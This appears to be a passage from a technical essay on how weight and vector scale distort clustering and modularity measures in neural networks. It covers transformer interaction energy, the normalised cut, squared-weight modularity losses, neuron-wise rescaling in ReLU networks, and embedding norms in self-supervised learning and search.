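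If A shrinks towards zero, every term approaches 1, wherever the tokens are. Multiplying A by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant, so the size of the weights acts as an inverse temperature. Geshkovski and colleagues attribute β in practical transformers to the typical size of Q and K and a fixed factor of 1/√d for vectors of d numbers. The learned constants in the normalisation step work in the same way. If they all equal g, every inner product is multiplied by g². With ALBERT's value of 0.44, that factor is about 0.19.

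Take A = aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single learned number, and place four unit vectors in a plane:

| Arrangement | a = 5 | a = 1 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 148.4 | 2.718 | 1.105 |
| Two pairs at opposite poles | 74.2 | 1.543 | 1.005 |
| Corners of a square | 37.6 | 1.272 | 1.0025 |

Suppose the tokens stay in two tight pairs and only a is trainable. The slope of the energy is then sinh(a). Starting from a = 1 with a step size of 0.1, about 20 steps of gradient descent reduce a to 0.1 and the energy from 1.543 to 1.005. This is well below the square's energy of 1.272 at a = 1, even though no token has moved.

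A small A also changes which arrangements the energy can distinguish. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) expands the energy for weak attention and finds that, to leading order, it depends only on the mean of the tokens. Two tight clusters at opposite poles have a mean of zero, as does a uniform spread. In the table, at a = 0.1, the single clump stands out from the other two arrangements, but the opposite pairs and the square differ by only 0.0025.

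The problem is worse if nothing restricts the sign of A. For tokens in a single clump, A = −I gives an energy of 0.37, and larger negative multiples bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A clump would then score better than any spread-out arrangement at a = 1. The energy is a convex function of A, so it has no false minima, and its gradient at A = 0 is mmᵀ, where m is the mean of the tokens. A = 0 is therefore the best choice when the tokens average zero, but otherwise the optimiser can lower the energy further by going past zero.

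Writing A as BᵀB rules out negative values, but the scale problem remains. The energy then depends on the inner products of the vectors Bxᵢ, whose lengths are not fixed. By Jensen's inequality, the minimum is again 1, which the network reaches when B sends every token to zero. The factor 1/(2β) in front of E does not prevent this, because β stays constant while B shrinks.

The remedy is to normalise after the last learned matrix, so that the energy is computed from Bxᵢ/‖Bxᵢ‖, and to choose β by hand. Fixing the size of A instead would not, alone, stop A from changing sign. Both options require choosing the temperature. As the table shows, that choice determines how much the energy responds to several clusters as opposed to one.

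### Measurements on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

Trained transformers have many features that the idealised model lacks, including general attention matrices, several attention heads in each layer, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong compares trained transformers with the theory. The first post, *Part 1*, covers four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of ALBERT, and BERT. The inputs were eight texts, ranging from two unrelated sentences to excerpts from the *Iliad* and a piece of Python code, plus a control that repeats a full stop. For comparison, the experimenters ran GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base with random weights of the same norm as the trained ones.

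They divided every token by its length before computing the inner products and the energy, and they used the same β values throughout. The length of the tokens and the size of the weights don't directly enter the measured energy, so any change in energy from one layer to the next reflects a change in the angles between tokens.

One measure of clustering was the share of token pairs with an inner product above 0.9. In trained GPT-2 Large and XL, this share stayed between about 0.01 and 0.16, while in GPT-2 Large with random weights it levelled off around 0.75. ALBERT applies the same block of weights repeatedly, so it can run for more passes than it did in training. Trained ALBERT Base had almost no pairs above 0.9 after its normal 12 passes, but nearly all its pairs were above 0.9 at greater depths. With random weights, it reached that level by about the third layer. Model size also matters,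 since trained GPT-2 Small reached a share of 0.87 to 0.97 on ordinary texts.

The experimenters conclude that the architecture pulls tokens together and that training counteracts this. The comparison supports this conclusion for GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base, the two models with a random counterpart. Matching the norms also rules out the simplest explanation, that the trained weights are larger or smaller overall. But it doesn't give the trained and random versions the same effective temperature. Random ALBERT spreads its attention almost evenly over all tokens, as a model with a very small β would, and this averaging could account for much of its rapid collapse.

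The results for the energy itself are harder to interpret. In the idealised model, the energy can never fall. In real models, the experimenters counted a fall only if the energy dropped by more than 0.1 per cent between layers. In the trained models, the energy rose overall but fell at least once for every model, text and value of β. Random ALBERT showed no falls at β = 0.1 or 1, but some at high β and great depth.

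*Part 1* is inconsistent about random GPT-2 Large. Its introduction suggests that the energy generally rises steadily with random weights, but in its detailed results the energy falls on most texts. If the detailed results are right, a falling energy is not a sign of training. The fall would not be very surprising either, because the proof that the energy rises depends on special attention matrices and leaves out the feedforward layers.

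*Yet Another Training Metric* (2025), a blog post about the Pythia language models, tracks the energy during training instead of from layer to layer. It compares the energy at the final layer with how far the model's predictions are from plain word frequencies. Early in training, the models predict little more than those frequencies, and the energy is high. The energy falls as the predictions start to depend on context, then later rises again while the predictions remain far from the word frequencies. The post divides by the token lengths to avoid numerical blow-up, but its author is unhappy with this because the lengths affect how confident the model's predictions are.

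GPT-2 and Pythia were trained to predict the next token, and BERT and ALBERT mainly to fill in hidden tokens. None of them was trained to minimise or maximise the interaction energy. The measurements therefore show how tokens are arranged in networks trained on language, but we can't tell from them whether an optimiser would exploit the scale of A if the energy were its objective.

### A theory of how training undoes clustering

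Isobe and colleagues explain mathematically why training might work against clustering. Their mean-field model replaces the individual tokens with a continuous distribution over the sphere. Attention pulls the distribution together, and a little random noise blurs it. The attention matrix A is fixed, and only the feedforward part is trainable. Training minimises a task loss at the final layer plus a penalty on the squared size of the feedforward weights.

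Here the energy has the opposite sign and an added term for the noise, so low energy means clustered. If A has positive eigenvalues with a single largest one, and the noise is weak, exactly two distributions have the lowest energy. One is concentrated around the direction that A stretches most, and the other is its mirror image.

The first result concerns a network that starts in one of these clustered states with its feedforward weights at zero. After one sufficiently small step of gradient descent, the tokens can leave the cluster near the final layers. The training signal fades exponentially as it travels back from the output, so the last layers change most. If the clustered state is a stationary point of the task loss, the step has no effect.

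The second result describes the best possible feedforward weights in a very deep network of total depth T. At depth t, the gap between the energy and its minimum is at most

C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

for some positive constants C and a. The bound is tiny in the middle and loose at both ends. Since large weights cost something, it pays to let attention gather the tokens, leave them clustered through most of the network, and do the work for the task at the end. Because this is an upper bound, it permits the tokens to spread out in the last layers but doesn't guarantee it. It also requires a starting distribution that already leans towards one of the clusters, and a task loss that doesn't vary too much relative to the penalty.

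Isobe and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 64 tokens on a circle. With their standard settings, all 20 runs showed early clustering, a long plateau and a late escape. The pattern held without noise and at depths of 40, 80 and 120, but strong noise degraded the clustering and the plateau. They present these runs as tests of a simplified model, not as an explanation of full-scale transformers. The LessWrong measurements don't confirm the theory either, because they included a fall in energy at any layer, while the theory is about the last layers.

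Scale has a limited role here because A doesn't change during training, which rules out the temperature loophole by assumption. The size of A still affects the rate a, which depends on the ratio of A's two largest eigenvalues and on λe^(−λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Rescaling A doesn't change the ratio, but reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 lowers λe^(−λ) from 0.37 to 0.09.

### Training on the energy itself

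Work on image and text representations comes closest to training directly on the interaction energy. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola (2020) trained encoders with a loss that contains the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖x − y‖²). For unit vectors, this is the logarithm of the interaction energy with β = 2t, up to a constant, and a low value means the representations are spread out. A second term pulls together two versions of the same input. Wang and Isola divided each output by its length after the encoder's last layer and kept t fixed, so neither the outputs nor a learned matrix could change the scale.

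Their experiments therefore show that training on such an energy can produce useful representations when the scale is fixed, but not what happens when it isn't. One could test this by training two copies of an encoder on the same energy, one with a learned matrix after the normalisation and one without, and recording the size of the matrix and the angles between the tokens. If the energy of the copy with the matrix fell while the matrix shrank and the angles barely changed, the optimiser would have lowered the energy by changing the scale instead of the structure.

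## Third view: use a measure that ignores scale

Fixing the scale works only if the constraint comes after the last learned matrix, and someone still has to choose the temperature. The third view replaces the energy with a measure that has the same value at every scale, and puts no constraint on the network. The measure is usually a ratio of two quantities that grow and shrink together. Examples are the ratio of within-group to total spread, used earlier for the four points on a line, and the silhouette coefficient.

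### Why a quotient has no slope towards shrinking

Let F and G be positive functions of a list of numbers x, such as the coordinates of all points or the weights of a network. Suppose both are homogeneous of degree k, so that multiplying x by s > 0 multiplies each by sᵏ. Their quotient Q = F/G then stays the same, so it is homogeneous of degree 0. By Euler's theorem, ⟨x, ∇Q⟩ = 0, whereas the k-means energy J has ⟨x, ∇J⟩ = 2J. Every gradient step on Q is therefore perpendicular to the direction of shrinking.

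A ratio ignores scale only if its numerator and denominator have the same degree. Dividing the k-means energy (degree 2) by the average distance between points (degree 1) leaves a measure of degree 1, which still falls when all the distances shrink by the same factor.

A plain sum over weights has the same weakness. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty to the loss that is larger for longer connections. They hope that neurons which work together will end up close together, as in a brain. But halving all the weights also lowers the penalty, without shortening any connection, and only the task loss works against shrinking the weights in this way.

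### The normalised cut

The best-known use of a quotient on a network's weights is in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which tests whether a trained network divides into groups of neurons that people could study separately. The paper treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if they have a connection, and the edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight.

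The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume vol(X) of a group X is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Let cut(X) be the total weight of the edges that join X to the rest of the network. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into groups X₁, …, Xₖ is

n-cut = Σᵢ cut(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

A low n-cut means the groups are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. Multiplying every weight in the network by s multiplies each cut and each volume by s, so the factor cancels in their ratio.

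Filan and colleagues also interpret n-cut/k as the probability that an edge chosen from a random cluster leads out of it. Suppose we split every edge in the middle, so that each of its two neurons keeps a stub with the weight of the whole edge. We then pick one of the k clusters at random, and pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. If we picked cluster Xᵢ, the stub leads out of it with probability cut(Xᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ). The average of these probabilities over the k clusters is n-cut/k.

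An example network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden ReLU neurons a and b, and outputs y₁ and y₂. Neuron a connects x₁ to y₁, and neuron b connects both x₁ and x₂ to y₂. All five weights are 1. One cluster contains x₁, a and y₁, and the other contains x₂, b and y₂. Only the edge from x₁ to b crosses between the clusters, and each cluster has a volume of 5, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The chance that an edge leaves a random cluster is 0.2. Doubling all the weights leaves the n-cut unchanged at 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.

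### Clusters in trained image classifiers

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large graphs. Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. They compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and take the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, so every neuron gets k coordinates, which k-means uses to sort the neurons into k groups. They used k = 12 for most experiments.

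A network can have a low n-cut because of the sizes of its weights rather than their arrangement. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, many arrangements give a low n-cut. To account for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled copies. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than expected from the shuffled copies.

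Their main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. After training, they pruned the networks, setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero in stages while training continued. Before any training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4. The results for MNIST, averaged over five networks, include these:

| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
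|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Standard, then pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout, then pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 penalty, then pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 |

(Dropout switches off random neurons during training. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the loss.)

In the first three rows, every network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, but the clusters are still far from separate. Dividing 8.35 by 12 gives 0.70, so in the most clusterable of these networks, an edge from a randomly chosen cluster leads outside it 70 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling.

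A quotient removes the overall size of the weights but still depends on how unequal they are, so the comparison with shuffled weights matters. In the last row, random arrangements of the weights produced by the L1 penalty are much easier to cut than the arrangement the network learned.

To find the cause of the clustering, Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. The n-cut stayed at its starting level until pruning, and afterwards it was no lower than in the shuffled copies. With 3,000 random images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten became relatively clusterable. So the clustering seems to come from learning something, not from gradient descent itself.

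The result also depends on the task. Some networks had to classify pairs of digits by their sum, ignoring multiples of ten, which should reward processing the two digits separately. After pruning, their n-cut was 8.46, compared with 9.18 for shuffled copies. When both digits were always the same, the gap was much smaller, at 8.92 compared with 9.04.

Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, were less consistent. Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes by a small margin, such as 2.906 against 2.938. Small convolutional networks were not relatively clusterable after pruning.

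The n-cut also has a degenerate solution. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that these low values were not very informative about the bulk of the network, and they retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

### The search for a scale-free definition

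The results also depend on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks, comparing each with 320 shuffled copies. The trained network scored lower than all its shuffled copies in 116 of the 120 comparisons that used 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but in none of the 40 that used two.

In *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a 2022 LessWrong post, Stephen Fowler looks for a definition of modularity that doesn't require choosing this number. Fowler calls such a definition "scale-free", where scale means how finely the graph is divided, not how large the weights are. The n-cut is already scale-free in the second sense.

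Fowler's example is a deck of 52 cards. An edge joins two cards if they share a suit or a face value, so each card has 12 edges within its suit and 3 within its value. Dividing the deck by value gives 13 clusters, and 12 of every card's 15 edges leave its cluster, so the n-cut is 13 × 12/15 = 10.4. Dividing by suit gives 4 × 3/15 = 0.8. Fowler's post has 0.2, which is the n-cut divided by the number of clusters. Putting two suits in each half gives 0.27, and leaving the deck whole gives 0. A lower n-cut is better, so fewer clusters score better whatever the natural groups are.

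One reader suggested n-cut/k as a natural scale-free measure, because it is a probability. For the deck, its values are 0.8 for 13 clusters, 0.2 for four, 0.13 for two and 0 for one, so the undivided deck still comes out best.

Fowler proposes calling k a natural number of modules if exactly one division into k clusters has the lowest n-cut. Two is not natural for the deck because there are three equally good ways to pair the suits. Fowler lists 1, 4, 13 and 52 as the natural numbers, but 13 fails the test. Keeping three suits whole and dividing the fourth into one group of four cards and nine single cards gives an n-cut of 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 + 9 = 10.4, which ties with the division by value.

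The proposal has the opposite problem when edges have weights, as they do in a neural network. Exact ties are then rare, so nearly every k would count as natural. Fowler recognises this and suggests that a better definition would need to measure how different two divisions are and treat nearly equal n-cuts as equal, but does not work out the details.

### Training for a low n-cut

Filan and colleagues then trained networks to be clusterable. The n-cut is awkward to minimise because it depends on a division into discrete groups, but the kth smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian can serve as a substitute. The Cheeger inequalities imply that a graph is easy to divide into k parts if this eigenvalue is low, and the eigenvalue usually has a gradient with respect to the weights. It also does not depend on overall scale, since multiplying all weights by s multiplies both D and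 A by s and leaves the Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), unchanged.

They added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, each with a weight of 0.1. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the digits were only 7 by 7 pixels. Each row gives the average of ten networks:

| Eigenvalues in loss | Pruned | n-cut | After shuffling | Below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
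| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

For pruned networks, the method widened the gap between the trained and shuffled n-cut from 0.32 to 0.80, but it lowered accuracy by almost four points. These results only partly support Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the method makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy.

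Without pruning, the n-cut did not improve relative to the shuffled copies. It fell by about 1.1, while theirs fell by 1.9 and ended up lower. A change in the distribution of weight sizes could therefore explain the whole fall.

A simpler method did better. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and between neurons with different tags by 0.6, which keeps the average absolute weight the same, and then trained as usual. In the larger MNIST networks, the n-cut was 8.72 before pruning and 5.75 after, compared with 10.07 and 9.20 for shuffled copies. Accuracy didn't suffer. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

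### The share of squared weight inside clusters

Four years later, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained networks on a quotient that needs no eigenvalues. Take the matrix W of weights between two layers, and assign each neuron in both layers to one of k clusters. Their measure of clusterability is

C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same cluster / Σ Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs

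C is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters, so a high value means the layer is modular. It runs from 0 to 1, and for random weights and k equal clusters it is about 1/k. Multiplying W by s multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by s², which leaves C unchanged. Squaring penalises large weights between clusters more than small ones and stops positive and negative weights from cancelling.

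They don't search for clusters before training. Instead they simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and let training fill the blocks. (The order of neurons within an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so this costs little.) The full loss is

L = L_CE − λ Σ C

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and for predicting text, and the sum runs over the matrices being made modular. One formula in the paper has a plus sign instead of the minus, but only the minus rewards a high C. The strength λ is 40 in the main text and 20 in the appendix, and they found similar results across a range of values. The idea goes back to *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), where Golechha, Cope and Schoots called it an "enmeshment loss". Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025.

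The loss raises C easily. In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering found two clusters with a C of only 0.6, when chance would give 0.5. The language model Pythia-70m started close to chance and ended close to 1 after two passes of fine-tuning:

| Clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
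| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 without errors while C reached 1 in every part trained for modularity. In GPT-2 Small, the matrices leading into the feedforward layers could reach a higher C than those leading out before performance dropped, except in the first layer.

Golechha and colleagues hoped the modules would also be easier to interpret. The best evidence for this comes from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each image class, they removed connections as long as performance held up, then counted the remaining parameters. The resulting circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one.

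They argue that the loss could not have caused this just by deleting connections between clusters, because only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters are such connections. In a layer of 64 by 64 weights with four equal clusters, however, 1,024 is the number of connections inside clusters, and 3,072 run between them. The argument still holds, because those 3,072 connections are only about 1 per cent of the network's parameters.

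The evidence that modules specialise is weaker. An early version of the paper reported that different modules handled different classes of CIFAR-10 images. The July 2025 version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that the modules do not bring the expected interpretability benefits. When the researchers trained a Gemma language model on chemistry questions, its clusters did not specialise by topic, and the modular model performed worse than the ordinary one.

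The results for GPT-2 are hard to reconcile. According to the appendix, about 30 per cent of samples needed several modules together in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model. But according to the main text, single modules of the modular GPT-2 failed on 80 per cent of samples, more than in the ordinary model.

### Neuron-wise rescaling

Both quotients cancel a factor that multiplies all the weights. But a ReLU network can also be rescaled separately at each hidden neuron. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c makes its output c times as large, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Dividing its outgoing weights by c then leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

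This neuron-wise rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists it as one of two classical symmetries of ReLU networks, along with reordering the neurons in a layer. A LessWrong post, *swap and scale*, describes the same two symmetries but allows c to be any non-zero number. In fact, c must be positive, because a negative c would make ReLU block inputs it used to pass. The rescaling also complicates measuring how flat a minimum of the loss is.

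In the small network with hidden neurons a and b, the first layer has three weights of 1. Two of them are inside a cluster, so C is 2/3. Multiplying b's incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10 changes the squared weights in the first layer to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, which raises C to 1.01/1.02, or about 0.99. All the weight in the second layer is inside clusters both before and after the change.

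| | Original | After rescaling b |
|---|---|---|
| C, first layer | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| C, second layer | 1 | 1 |
| n-cut | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| y₂ when both inputs are 1 | 2 | 2 |
| y₂ without the connection from x₁ to b | 1 | 1 |

By either measure the network now looks almost perfectly modular, although y₂ depends on x₁ exactly as much as before. The last row matters most for interpretability. The connection from x₁ to b now has a weight of only 0.1, but anyone who ignored it would still get only half the correct output.

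A little algebra explains how this gets past the quotient. For each neuron n in the second of the two layers that W connects, let qₙ be its total squared incoming weight and rₙ the share of it that comes from the neuron's own cluster. Then

C = Σ qₙrₙ / Σ qₙ

So C is an average of the neurons' own shares, weighted by qₙ. Neuron a has a share of 1, and b has a share of 1/2. Rescaling b doesn't change its share, but it cuts b's weight in the average from 2 to 0.02.

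Gradient descent can find this direction. If a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by c, the slope of C at c = 1 is 2qₙ(rₙ − C)/Σq. This slope is negative for every neuron with a below-average share, so a loss that rewards a high C shrinks those neurons' incoming weights. In the example, the slope is −2/9 for b and +2/9 for a. The two slopes add up to zero because C ignores overall scale, but C still changes when only one neuron is rescaled.

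### How the two papers deal with rescaling

In an appendix, Filan and colleagues point out that weights close to zero make a network easier to cut, so training for clusterability would induce this kind of rescaling without making the network more modular in any real sense. After every gradient step, they therefore rescale each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias together have length √2, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. They chose √2 to match a standard way of initializing weights.

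Their method combines the third view with the second, using the quotient to cancel overall scale and a fixed length to set the scale of each neuron. Applied to the small network, it gives the same weights whether or not someone has rescaled b first, and C is 0.75 in both cases. This is the plain average of the two neurons' shares, because all neurons now have the same qₙ.

The value depends on the convention. Giving all the outgoing weights the same length would also remove the loophole, but C would then be 2/3. Filan and colleagues describe this step only for networks they train to be clusterable. Their measurements of ordinary networks use the trained weights unchanged. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it mixes the weights of neurons that have small incoming weights with those of neurons that have large ones.

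Golechha and colleagues don't mention neuron-wise rescaling, and their loss doesn't prevent it. Their image classifiers use ReLU without biases, so rescaling leaves the outputs exactly unchanged. GPT-2 and Pythia use a smooth variant of ReLU, so rescaling preserves their outputs only approximately. Rescaling can lower the loss most freely when the loss covers only the matrices leading into a feedforward layer, as in one of their GPT-2 experiments, because C then doesn't depend on the outgoing weights.

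But rescaling can't explain all their results. A weighted average never exceeds its largest member, so rescaling alone can't raise C above the share of the most modular neuron. With four clusters, Pythia started at 0.24. Unless some neurons already took nearly all their input from one cluster, reaching 0.97 required changes in where neurons get their input. A few modular neurons with large incoming weights could produce a C of 0.97 even if many neurons with small incoming weights stayed mixed, so the score doesn't show that most neurons changed.

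The smaller circuits on CIFAR-10 are better evidence of a change in structure. Golechha and colleagues removed connections based on how each removal affected performance, and deleting a connection has the same effect before and after rescaling. A network that had only rescaled its neurons would have kept circuits of the same size. For the other experiments, a simple check would be to report the plain average of the neurons' shares next to C. If C were much higher than this average, part of the score would come from the relative sizes of the neurons' weights.

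A more ambitious approach is to stop measuring modularity on the raw weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many sets of weights implement the same function. It compares two sets of weights by the average squared difference between the networks' outputs on the training data, which is zero for the two versions of the small network. It also defines an effective parameter count, which in simple cases is the number of weights minus the number of independent ways to change them without changing the function. The small network has five weights and one free rescaling for each of its two hidden neurons, so it has three effective parameters.

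Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of a network that doesn't depend at all on its parameterisation would need only this many parameters. They propose looking for modules in such a description, and argue heuristically that modular networks should have more of this freedom than others. Their practical technique, the Interaction Basis, removes only the part of this freedom that arises when the activations in a layer, or the gradients passed back to it, are linearly dependent.

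## Fourth view: scale carries information and should not be discarded

Supporters of the fourth view object to treating scale as a nuisance, because the length of a vector can carry information that its direction lacks, such as how familiar an input is to the network. Length also affects training even when the loss doesn't depend on it. The most common measure that doesn't depend on length is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

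### The gradient of cosine similarity

Let z be a vector that training can move, and let v be its partner, which has length 1. Their cosine similarity is c = ⟨z, v⟩/‖z‖, and the quotient rule gives

∇c = v/‖z‖ − ⟨z, v⟩z/‖z‖³ = (v − c·z/‖z‖)/‖z‖

The term c·z/‖z‖ is the part of v that points along z. Subtracting it leaves the part of v perpendicular to z, which has length sin φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to z and has length sin φ/‖z‖. Euler's theorem also implies that the gradient is perpendicular to z, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale. The length is divided by ‖z‖ because the same sideways movement of the tip turns a long vector less than a short one.

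A step of size η along this gradient changes the squared length, by Pythagoras, to

‖z‖² + η² sin²φ/‖z‖²

So with cosine similarity, z gets longer with every step unless it already points in the same direction as v or exactly the opposite one. The k-means energy makes vectors shrink instead.

The growth slows down learning. Take φ = 90° and η = 0.1. A vector of length 1 turns by 5.7 degrees in one step. A vector of length 10 turns by only 0.057 degrees, because the step is a tenth as long and each unit of movement turns the vector a tenth as far. When both vectors have length ρ and both move, a small step raises their cosine similarity by about 2η sin²φ/ρ². Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove that this is an upper bound. (Their proof needs φ to be at most 90 degrees, but the approximation holds at any angle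 if the steps are small enough.)

They also simulated a penalty on vector length. At moderate strength, vectors with initial lengths of 1, 4 and 7 needed 64, 526 and 1,080 steps to line up with their partners. The researchers conclude that the quadratic slowdown persists, but the second and third times are only about 8 and 17 times the first, while quadratic growth would make them 16 and 49 times the first. The growth is slower possibly because the penalty shortens the long vectors along the way. With a much stronger penalty, the representation collapsed.

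### What the length of a representation encodes

Draganov and colleagues study self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. The network receives two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to give them representations that point the same way. The SimCLR method also pushes the representations of different photographs apart. SimSiam only pulls matching pairs together, and prevents collapse by blocking the gradient on one side of each pair.

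Every step lengthens a vector, so the kinds of input that the network sees often should end up with long representations. In a small simulation with four classes, the more frequent classes did have longer vectors on average.

Draganov and colleagues then trained both methods on CIFAR-10 and measured the lengths of other images' representations, relative to an average of 1 for the training images. New images from CIFAR-10 averaged 0.93 with SimCLR and 0.72 with SimSiam, while images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, averaged 0.42 and 0.37. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, new images from that dataset averaged 0.91 and 0.65, and CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.74 and 0.43. Length therefore depends on whether the network was trained on this kind of image and, especially with SimSiam, on whether it was trained on this particular one.

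Length also tracked how clear an image was, so keeping only the directions loses information about clarity. The researchers sorted images by the length of their representations and classified each one by its nearest neighbours, using only angles. Accuracy rose steadily with length on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. People also agreed more often on what an image showed when its representation was long.

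### How length affects training

If long vectors slow down learning, starting with short ones should help. Draganov and colleagues tested this by dividing all of a network's weights by a constant before training (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam). The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent. In the unbalanced dataset, some classes have far more images than others.

| Method and data | Ordinary start | Smaller weights |
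|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| SimSiam, ImageNet subset | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| SimCLR, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| SimSiam, unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 61.7 |

Dividing the weights changes more than the length of the output, so these gains could have other causes. Dino, whose loss doesn't use cosine similarity, fell from 43.7 to 29.0 per cent, which is some evidence against this. A cleaner test leaves the network unchanged and multiplies each gradient by the length of the vector, which cancels the division by ‖z‖. This raised SimCLR's accuracy from 56.6 to 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 24.3 to 29.1 per cent on an unbalanced version. But training failed on the ImageNet subset, with 1 per cent accuracy, and for methods like SimSiam.

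Growth isn't guaranteed when the vectors share weights. SimSiam's representations sometimes shrank even without any penalty on the weights.

The absolute length of a representation means little when comparing networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, SimCLR representations had an average length of 81 after ordinary training (79.6 per cent accuracy), 2.1 with smaller initial weights (79.9 per cent) and 175 with the corrected gradient (80.5 per cent). So the information is in a vector's length relative to others from the same network.

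### When length improves a comparison

Length can also be useful when comparing vectors. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained search systems that represent queries and documents as vectors, dividing out both lengths, neither, or only one. A query's length multiplies every document's score equally, so only the documents' lengths can change their order. With a network called Contriever, keeping only the document's length raised the ranking score on a hard set of reasoning questions from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. On data similar to the training set, the score rose only from 57.0 to 57.5.

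The benefit depended on the task and on earlier training. On sentence similarity, the inner product did no better than cosine similarity (correlations with human judgements of 0.784 and 0.788), and keeping only one of the two lengths cut the correlation to about 0.4. In search, the inner product did much worse than cosine similarity when the weights were randomly initialised. Feng and Watanabe conclude that length helps when the two sides of a comparison have different roles, and that cosine similarity is better when they are interchangeable.

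By this rule, a clustering measure that compares points with each other should ignore length. It is less clear whether a measure that compares points with cluster centres should too. The closest task they tested was classifying images by comparing them with an average vector for each class. Keeping only the image's length during training gave 73.1 per cent accuracy, against 69.0 for cosine similarity. But the image's length multiplies its scores for all classes equally, so it can't change which class scores highest. It helps only during training, where it acts as a separate inverse temperature for each image.

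Using length from the start can also bring back the scale shortcut. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained networks to match text and images. When they used the inner product throughout, the cosine similarity of matching pairs correlated at −0.78 with the logarithm of the product of their vectors' lengths. Pairs that were less well aligned tended to have longer vectors, as one would expect if the network used length to make up for poor alignment. Training on cosine similarity first and switching to the inner product later weakened the correlation to −0.11. Networks trained this way also scored 59.0 on a broad set of matching tasks, compared with 57.2 for those trained only on cosine similarity.

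### Cosine similarities that training never determined

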